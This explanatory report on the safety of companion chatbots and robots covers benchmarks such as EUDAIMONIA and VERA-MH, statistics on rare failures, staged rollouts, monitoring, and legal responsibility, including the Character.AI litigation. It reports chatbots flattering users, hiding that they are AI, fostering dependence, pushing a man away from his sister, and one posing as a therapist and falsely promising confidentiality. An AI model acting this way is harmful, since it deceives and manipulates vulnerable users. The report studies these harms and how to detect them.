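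Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the team tests this cause by running Arthur's question 200 times on each model. The false answer, that Mary is outside, comes up 31 times (15.5%) with the backup model and never with the main model. The main model's true rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, so losing the connection made the false answer roughly ten times as likely, or more. The team can run this test only if the log includes the model's version, settings and full instructions, which the draft standard allows but doesn't require.

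Arthur had wandered out alone twice that winter, so he might have gone anyway. It is clearer why he waited four hours on the path. The robot noticed he was missing but alerted nobody, because its alarm also needed the Wi-Fi. The company should store the safety rules on the robot, limit the backup model to a few prepared replies, and add a mobile connection for alarms. It should then check every other robot of this type, since they would all fail the same way.

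### A checklist for robots

These duties apply to a robot or toy but not to a chatbot on a screen:

- Enforce limits on speed, force and forbidden actions in a controller that the language model can't override.
- Test the robot around people as frail, small or unsteady as its real users, and around pets.
- Fit a stop button that anyone in the room can reach and understand.
- Give the camera a shutter and the microphone a switch that physically disconnects it, and make it obvious to visitors when either is on.
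- If a user can't consent, ask whoever may decide for her, and take the robot away if she seems frightened of it.
- Keep safety functions working without the internet, and basic functions working if the company closes.
- Compare the robot with a soft toy or doll before claiming that it has therapeutic benefits.
- Explain how to clean, charge and repair it, and state how many years of security updates the buyer will get.
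- Include a log that can explain an accident, and tell the household what it records and who can open it.
- Print the model and a contact for reporting accidents on the robot itself, and investigate near misses as well as injuries.
- Provide a reset that erases the family's data from both the robot and the company's servers before someone sells it or gives it to another child.

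## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Most ethical guidelines are harder to test than a robot's stop button, which anyone can check in a few seconds. When Haran and colleagues tried their checklist on Woebot, a widely used mental health chatbot, they had trouble assessing its transparency. Woebot scored well, but its makers had put crucial information deep in their documents, where users would struggle to find it.

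To test a guideline, a team has to restate it as behavior that an outsider could observe. "Be open about being a machine" might become "if a user treats the chatbot as a person, the next reply says that it is an AI". The team then collects realistic messages that give the chatbot a chance to fail, scores the replies, and checks those scores against human ratings.

### How EUDAIMONIA works

Huang and colleagues followed these steps to turn their Social AI Design Code into EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. It covers nine requirements that a single reply can break, such as those against flattery and invented life stories. It leaves out notifications and time limits because no single reply shows how a product handles them.

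The messages come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users let researchers record in return for free access. The team wanted ordinary chat in which ChatGPT had broken the code. Such cases are rare, so they filtered in stages. A small AI model cut 1.4 million English opening messages to 561,000 that looked like casual conversation. That model and two stronger ones then searched ChatGPT's replies for violations. After the team removed near-duplicates, 322 messages remained. They also had AI models rewrite other real messages to make a chatbot more likely to break the code, while keeping the topic and tone. This added 647 messages, for a total of 969.

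One message can test several requirements. For example, if a user says that nobody else understands him, a chatbot may flatter him, claim to feel affection for him or offer to replace his friends. The team had three older models answer every message and added a check wherever one of them broke a requirement, which brought the total to 3,147.

Finally, 26 models answered each message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies against written instructions for each requirement. Under the instructions on emotion, for instance, "I'd be happy to help" is acceptable as a convention, but "that makes me happy" is a violation.

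### How the models did

Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks (13.8%) and Grok-3 the most (67.3%). Across all 26 models, the most common failures were not disclosing that the chatbot is an AI and offering the chatbot in place of human relationships, each of which occurred in 63% of the relevant checks.

The overall ranking can mislead a company that cares about one particular requirement. Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53.1% of the relevant checks, compared with 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came sixth overall.

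More capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Grok-4.7 on a general capability index but failed more checks (28.6% and 19.2%). Extended thinking made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 30.8% of checks without it and 30.9% with the largest thinking allowance. Size helped a little within the Qwen3 family, where the failure rate fell from 65.1% to 54.9% as the models grew eightfold.

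The researchers also kept back 229 conversations of two to five turns as an unpublished test. All 15 models they could compare failed at least once in a larger share of these conversations than of the opening messages. For Grok-4.7, the share rose from 32% to 39%. Part of the increase occurs because every extra reply is another chance to fail, and two models failed a slightly smaller share of individual checks than on the opening messages. But Claude Opus 4.6 went from failing 30.8% of checks to 64.7%, and fell from sixth place to 14th of 16, which a company that tested only opening replies would have missed.

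### How far to trust the scores

Using an AI judge is the obvious weakness. In a first comparison, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was 86.7%, and chance alone would have produced about 54%, so κ is (0.867 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.71. That is respectable, but the judge was much weaker on flattery in a second comparison, matching people's verdicts 70% of the time, compared with 90% agreement between people.

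The choice of judge affects the scores but barely affects the ranking. GPT-5.4 found engagement hooks in 79% of the relevant replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49% of the same replies. A failure rate therefore means little unless the company names the judge, and a team comparing two versions of its chatbot needs to use the same judge for both.

Single verdicts are also unstable. When Huang and colleagues reworded 18 messages without changing their meaning, the verdict flipped in 21.9% of comparisons, about equally often in each direction. The rewording probably didn't cause all of those flips, because a model's replies vary even when the message stays the same. Teams should run each message several times, in several wordings.

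The rewritten messages are less natural than the researchers believe. Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones, and were right only 20 times out of 70 (29%). The researchers conclude that the two are indistinguishable, but people who couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time. The low score suggests that the rewrites differ from real messages in a way that readers mistake for a sign of human writing. This difference matters less because models that did well on the real messages also tended to do well on the rewritten ones.

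The benchmark's omissions are a bigger problem for companion chatbots. It covers English small talk, and its filters removed role-play and invented characters, which are the main attraction of an app like Character.AI. The models also answered without a persona. A model's good score is therefore not enough reason to release a companion built on it, and the operator has to test the finished product.

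People can also reject the code itself. It prohibits expressing emotion, so a judge might fail even a polite "I'm glad you told me". It also treats "Wow!" and "honestly" as attempts to sound human. An operator who disagrees with these requirements can ignore them and still use the scores for the other requirements.

### Tests of companionship and crisis response

Other benchmarks reward some of what EUDAIMONIA penalises. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) scores how well models provide emotional companionship, and acknowledges that its measures don't address dependence or privacy in long-term use. A very affectionate chatbot could do well on this benchmark and badly on EUDAIMONIA. *CompanionBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, tries to score the substance of a reply separately from its warmth, because a single empathy score can reward flattery. It also uses simulated users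 who react to what the chatbot says, rather than a fixed list of messages.

Clinicians helped design VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. An AI model plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns. A second AI model judges the chatbot by answering up to 35 questions, nearly all of them yes or no. The developer can see which question the chatbot failed on, and a full run costs about $220.

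*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version against the ratings of six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the main AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. In half of the conversations, that judge rated the chatbot as having failed to ask about suicidal thoughts or safety when it should have.

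But the four AI judges tested caught only 77–85% of the cases that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. When the clinicians disagreed with each other, most often one gave a reply that rating and another rated it "best practice". All of the clinicians and researchers worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, so an outside replication would be useful.

VERA-MH is in English, and its simulated users are mostly American. It scores only the chatbot's text, so a chatbot gets no credit for showing a pop-up with a crisis line or transferring the user to a human counsellor. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't measure whether a chatbot follows up when someone returns.

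### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a chatbot handled all 180 VERA-MH conversations with at-risk users correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 180 conversations, that is 1.7%. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicated a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If 1.7% of them got a bad response, that would be about 20,000 people a week.

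If a team tests 30,000 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 10,000 failures a day. To lower this upper limit to one failure a day, the team would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, equal to three days of the product's entire traffic. At VERA-MH's cost of about $1.10 per conversation, the tests would cost $330 million.

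The 3/n rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If their judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), and the 10,000 possible failures become 12,500. The rule holds only if test conversations resemble real ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that failures can become much more common when use differs from what developers prepared for.

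A 30-turn conversation can't reveal dependence that takes months to develop, however many times the team repeats it. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long before accepting a finding of no harm.

Developers can predict some failures before anyone sees them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test message is to produce a bad reply, even if it hasn't produced one yet. They found that the risk from the worst message grows predictably as the number of messages increases. Suppose the worst of 100 messages gets a bad reply one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 gets one time in 10³. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in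 messages, the worst of 10,000 will get a bad reply one time in 10^1.5 (about 32), and the worst of 100,000 one time in 10^0.75 (about 6).

When the researchers used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Those messages asked for dangerous information, so the method may work less well for harms that build up over many chats. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) save effort differently in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by spending more of the test on partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure.

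### Releasing in stages

No practical test before release can rule out rare failures, so the first weeks after release are part of the test. An operator with 10 million users might give an update to 0.1% of them, then 1%, then 10%, and then everyone. It should pick these users at random, because enthusiasts who volunteer for early versions may cope with them better than most people. The selected users should know that they have a new version and be able to return to the previous one.

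If 10 million users have 100 million conversations a day, the first stage of release covers 100,000 of those conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would then happen about ten times a day, often enough to notice. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 a year would almost certainly not appear until full release, when it would cause about two cases a week.

When an operator releases an update, it should keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months. Otherwise, if users become lonelier, the operator can't tell whether the update caused it or whether they get lonelier every winter.

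### Monitoring without reading everything

Software can count many warning signs without staff seeing a conversation, but storing a label next to a user's name can still expose her. Randomised response reduces this risk. Each user's phone labels her chats itself and tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the true label, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. If 26% of phones report yes, the true share is 2 × (26% − 25%), or 2%. A yes from one phone raises the chance that the label applies to its owner from 2% to only about 6%.

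The added noise makes changes harder to detect. To notice a rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, the company would need about 1.3 million phones in each group, compared with 36,600 without the noise. Frequent reports would also gradually reveal the truth about the user, so the phone should send them rarely.

Staff still have to read some conversations, and some of these should be chosen at random. If staff read only the ones the software flags, they won't find out what it misses. Surveys can cover what happens away from the screen. They should go to a random sample of users, and the company should follow up with some of those who don't answer.

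Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. The complaint form should be open to people without an account, such as relatives, because the person being harmed may be the least likely to complain. But the number of complaints can't show how common a harm is, because it also rises when a newspaper covers the subject or the company makes the reporting button easier to see. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance on medicines advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often side effects occur.

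Outside researchers can look for problems that a company would prefer not to find. Huang and colleagues had to rely on the WildChat dataset, which they say may not reflect how people use newer products. Companies could give researchers test accounts before release and summary data afterwards, and promise not to ban them for posing as users. Researchers should be free to publish their findings after giving the company time to fix anything dangerous.

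### How a harmful update would show up

Suppose an update makes a companion more affectionate. The operator gives it to 500,000 randomly chosen users, while another 500,000 keep the old version. These invented figures show what the operator might see, assuming the old version's figures stay constant.

| Measure | Old version | New, week 1 | New, week 2 | New, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per user per day | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
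| Rated replies that get a thumbs-up | 80% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Users who chat for over three hours after midnight | 1.00% | 1.02% | 1.10% | 1.25% |
| Surveyed users who skipped seeing friends to chat | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Complaints per 100,000 users | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The update looks like a success by messages and ratings, but not by the late-night figures. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance, is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500,000), or about 0.02 percentage points. The difference in week 1 is one standard error and could easily be luck, but it grows to five standard errors by week 2 and more than twelve by week 4.

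The survey is slower to show the problem. With 10,000 answers per group, its standard error is 0.2 points, so even the week 4 gap is only two standard errors. The complaint counts are too small to be useful, at 20 against 15 in week 4.

Some people who chat all night are shift workers, but random assignment should put about the same number of them in each group, so the update caused the increase. If everyone had the new version, the week 4 gap would mean 25,000 more people chatting late into the night each week.

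The operator should decide what will trigger a rollback before it sees any results, because good ratings make it tempting to explain away a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The trigger also has to account for repeated checking. If the team checks five measures every day for 30 days at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect seven or eight false alarms from a harmless update. If it waits for a difference of four standard errors, the chance of any false alarm is below 1%. A reasonable rule would stop the rollout at four standard errors and restore the old version if the estimated harm exceeds a limit set in advance, unless users prove better off in some other way.

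Grave harms are too rare for an alarm based on weekly counts to catch an increase quickly. Suppose the old version leads to an average of two serious cases a week, and the operator sets the alarm to go off at seven. Chance alone would trigger it in about 0.5% of weeks. But if an update tripled the average to six, the alarm would go off in only 39% of weeks, so detecting the change would take about two and a half weeks on average. The team should therefore investigate every serious case as it arrives. A single reply that helps someone plan a suicide is reason enough to halt a rollout until the team knows why the chatbot produced it.

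Rolling back can also upset people who have grown attached to the new version. This is another reason to release updates in small stages, since reversing an update after two weeks affects far fewer people than withdrawing it from everyone a year later. To be able to roll back, the company also has to keep the old version ready to run.

After a rollback, the company should publish an incident report that states what went wrong, which version was responsible, how many people received it, how the company found out and what it changed. Companies rarely volunteer this information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but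 not to the public. Publication can improve safety. The same paper cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

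## Making designers answerable

Few laws require a company to tell the public when its chatbot has harmed people, and most American companion chatbot laws do little about dependence in adults. A company can therefore obey the law while running a chatbot that it knows is making some users lonelier.

Designers can foresee harms that users can't. XiaoIce's makers were worried about addiction in 2018, while someone who downloads a companion app today hasn't seen the company's trial results. Designers also control the product. An engineer can remove a guilt-inducing goodbye for 10 million people in an afternoon, but each user can only resist it for herself. It is unfair for a company to keep the profits from heavy use while families deal with any harm. Users are vulnerable to designers' choices, partly because companions encourage them to confide. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting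 the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to people who are vulnerable to our actions, even if we never promised them anything.

These reasons don't apply equally to everyone at a company. A junior engineer who has never seen the wellbeing surveys controls part of the product but can foresee little. An executive who has read the surveys and sets the targets can't claim to have foreseen so little.

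### Free choice and neutral tools

Companies can argue that adults choose to use their products, but this defense covers only risks that users know about and that fall on the users themselves. An adult who knows the risks and prefers her AI companion to a party is mostly responsible for how she spends the evening. If a company's own trial found that a new version leaves more people isolated, and the company did not disclose this, its users have not accepted that risk. A user also can't accept a risk on behalf of somebody else, such as a relative he comes to see as an enemy.

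A chatbot's design affects how attached people become to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to some versions of the same model than to others. Designers have to choose how warm a chatbot is, and they are responsible for that choice.

### The problem of many hands

The objection that no single person caused the harm is harder to answer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper on public officials. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult even in principle to establish who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected the usual approaches of blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Leaders often couldn't have known what their staff were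 doing, and blaming everyone equally ignores how much more some people did than others.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She added that people treat software bugs as inevitable, blame the computer for human decisions, and let companies own software without being liable for it. Blaming the computer is especially tempting with a chatbot, because no person wrote the harmful reply.

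Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a man to stop seeing his sister. A manager had set a target for longer chats, and an engineer had added a reward to meet it. A tester had noticed that the chatbot seemed possessive, and an executive had approved the launch after seeing only the good ratings. Under Thompson's approach, the manager and the engineer are responsible if they could have foreseen what the reward would do. The executive is responsible for not asking what the testers had found. The tester did part of her job, and how much more she should have done depends on whether anyone would have listened.

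The manager's and the executive's shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If each could have prevented the harm, neither is less responsible because the other also failed to prevent it.

Sharing the work of checking a product can make it safer or less safe. If five people each independently catch half of all faults, only about 3% get through. If each relies on the others and catches only one fault in 20, about 77% get through.

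### From the model's developer to the user

The same problem arises between companies. The table suggests how to divide responsibility for a typical companion chatbot.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | Why gaps arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and model updates | Flattery, dangerous answers, warning operators of changes | It may never see the finished product |
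| Operator | Persona rules, memory, notifications, age checks, monitoring | The product as a whole | It can't inspect how the developer trained the model |
| Persona's creator | The character's description and opening lines | Characters written to harm or deceive | The creator may be anonymous, or a child |
| App store | Listing and age rating | Accurate ratings and acting on complaints | It relies on what the operator tells it |
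| User | What he types and what he does with the replies | Deliberate misuse, such as harassing someone | He may be a child, deluded or dependent |

The operator should answer for the whole product because it is best placed to see the finished chatbot and its users together. But Allmendinger and colleagues point out that developers can change their systems without notifying the companies that deploy them, so an operator can end up running a different model from the one on which it tested its crisis protocol. The operator's contract with the developer should require advance notice of changes and let the operator keep the old version while it tests the new one.

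Personas written by users create another gap in accountability. A teenager may write a jealous boyfriend persona in ten minutes and then forget about it while 100,000 people talk to it. The operator can't review every persona, but could review each one before it reaches, say, 1,000 users.

App stores can also miss obvious problems. Knox and colleagues note that xAI's Grok app included a companion that pushed sexually explicit role-play while the app's iPhone version was reportedly rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Both xAI and Apple could have acted on this.

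### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts are starting to use product liability law to assign responsibility for chatbots. Under this law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if the maker took reasonable care. Many courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and a missing warning can also count as a defect. But the law applies to products, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products.

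Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's central ruling that the app is a product to the extent that the claims concern defects in the app rather than the ideas it expresses. Garcia alleged that the app lacked age checks and ways to report problems, among other defects.

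The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. The judge allowed the negligence claim because, she reasoned, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Foresight and control are thus grounds for legal as well as moral responsibility. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

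The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its output, so design can't be separated from expression. He also fears that developers will stop licensing their models if they are liable for other companies' products. A third argument, that the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online, became weaker a month after the ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

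Goldman's point about the line between design and expression holds for some features. For example, a chatbot that begs a user to stay does so in words. But a company can add an age check or stop rewarding long conversations without banning any idea, so at least these features seem to be on the design side of the line.

No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

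The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though they may follow it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares the case to the litigation over social media addiction, in which users also sued over design features such as endless feeds and notifications. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects a long series of cases. The pending suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', could produce a verdict on questions that Garcia's settlement left open.

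### Regulators and a bankrupt company

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices within 45 days, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, approve characters (including user-created ones), and enforce their own rules. The inquiry imposed no penalty.

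States have gone further by taking company leaders to court along with their companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026, alleging that the company marketed its product as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Suing leaders personally makes it harder for them to shift responsibility to the company, but the states will still have to prove what each of them knew and did.

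Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Legal pressure can therefore help bankrupt a company, but that may not help the people it has harmed, who have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets.

The bankruptcy also shows that voluntary safeguards guarantee little. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains the states' concern that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors because they were not compulsory. Promises about privacy were also unreliable. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just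 between you and me." The company later included users' private conversations in the assets it offered for sale.

Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of user data (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named the winning bidder and said the buyer would receive adults' accounts and chat histories to keep the service running, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The sale still needed court approval.

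### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these disclosures cover the harms AI causes. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies. They used AI models, checked against a human coder, to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk.

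In half of these cases (950), the company did not name the risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 44.5% it named the risk both times, and in 5.2% only afterwards. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Coverage of overreliance and unsafe use, the type closest to emotional dependence, was between these two figures but below half. Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose such risks from their chatbots.

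By one measure, disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning counts as disclosure. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in 2024, the incident counted as disclosed because Alphabet's filings had named that type of risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to what had happened.

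The study leaves out private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It also relies on databases that miss incidents the press never covered. Omitting a risk from these filings isn't necessarily illegal, since the filings exist to protect investors. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it, and that fines could lead them to disclose more. The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers had no data on what each incident cost the company.

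### Are ethics guidelines mainly public relations?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, then called the result "ethics washing". He complained that industry representatives had objected to firm limits, or "red lines", and that the final text no longer contained any.

Guidelines can also fail when everyone involved is sincere. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. This instruction made no observable difference to their decisions. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, but many companies do little more.

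A company's private rules can be worse than its public ones. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

It is therefore often fair to call ethical guidelines public relations, but even insincere ones can be useful. Critics can quote them, employees can appeal to them, and a state can sue over a false promise, as Kentucky is doing over Character.AI's claims of safety. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to be vague, because no one can prove that they broke a promise to "be responsible".

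A meaningful guideline forbids something profitable and is specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company breaks it. One example is "Our chatbot never asks a user to stay after a goodbye." The company should also name the person who enforces the guideline and publish the exceptions it makes. The best evidence that a company follows its guidelines is a record of launches it refused or delayed because of them, since those decisions cost money.

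### Turning responsibility into procedure

Every serious risk needs one named owner, with a budget and a deputy. If a committee owns the risk of dependence, each member can assume that another is watching it. The owner must be able to stop a launch, and only the chief executive should be able to overrule her, in writing, with a copy to the board. Some expert testers thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but they had no power to stop its launch.

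Pay incentives can undo all of this. Wells Fargo trained its staff not to open accounts that customers hadn't asked for, but its sales targets rewarded opening more accounts. Employees opened millions of accounts without permission, and in 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million.

Suppose a chatbot's product manager can earn a $50,000 bonus, 80% of it for growth and 20% for safety. She earns $40,000 if she launches a change that raises growth but fails its safety test, and only $10,000 if she drops the change and misses her growth target. The company should pay the growth part only if the product stays within its safety limits, so that launching the harmful change earns her nothing. She would then have a reason to hide the harm, so the people who measure it shouldn't report to her.

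The company should also write down why it approved or refused each major change. This record can protect the company by showing how it responded to a warning, and without one the company is more likely to repeat its mistakes. Lawyers may reasonably advise against keeping such a record. Garcia alleged that Google employees had raised concerns about the chatbot model in 2021, and Judge Conway held that this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. But laws such as California's SB 1119 now require written assessments anyway.

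Meta's case shows that approval from a company's own ethicist isn't enough. Outside reviewers, including clinicians, should receive a fixed fee whatever they conclude, see the raw data, and be free to publish. The company should publish results as well. Tobey and colleagues note that some state laws require operators to post their crisis protocols online. Users also need to know how often the chatbot followed them.

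A company with ten employees can't give each of these jobs to a different person, but it can make sure that whoever gains most from a launch doesn't approve its risks.

### A warmer voice, from proposal to decision

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users, and some of them think its voice sounds bored. A product manager proposes a warmer voice that laughs softly and sighs when the user says goodbye. She has to state how the change would benefit users and what the company hopes to gain, which is 4% more subscriptions.

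A staff psychologist is responsible for the risk of dependence. About 2 million users have set themselves a daily time limit, and 20% of them exceed it in a typical week. The company randomly assigns 40,000 of these users, with their consent, to the old or the new voice for eight weeks. Before the trial starts, the psychologist writes down that she will approve the new voice only if the data rule out a rise of more than one percentage point in the share of users who exceed their limit.

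| Who signs | What they certify | Evidence | First version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Users benefit | Satisfaction rises from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 | Approves |
| Staff psychologist | Dependence stays within the limit | 21.2% exceed their time limit, against 20.0% with the old voice | Refuses |
| Clinician who owns crisis response | The voice handles danger as well as before | No failures in 600 scripted calls | Approves |
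| Head of accessibility | It works equally well for all groups | Matched calls in eight accents and with hearing-aid users | Approves |
| Outside statistician | The team followed its plan | Raw data and the original plan | Confirms |
| Chief executive | The final decision | All of the above | Accepts the refusal |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 0.4 to 2.0 points, so the voice fails the psychologist's test. At the best estimate of 1.2 points, 24,000 more people would exceed their own limits each week. The product manager objects that some of them were enjoying a good conversation, which is probably true. But they had set the limits themselves, and a small rise in satisfaction is a weak reason to make those limits harder to keep.

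If the chief executive wanted to launch anyway, he would have to sign a statement giving his reasons, and the company would publish it. He accepts the refusal, and the designers remove the sigh and make the goodbye brisk. In a second trial of the same size, 20.1% of users exceed their limits, compared with 20.0% with the old voice. The interval for the difference now runs from −0.7 to 0.9 points, which is within the psychologist's limit. The clinician and the head of accessibility repeat their tests because the voice has changed, and the statistician checks the new data.

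Everyone signs the approval this time. The old voice remains available, and a random group of users keeps it for comparison. The approval expires after six months unless the psychologist signs again.
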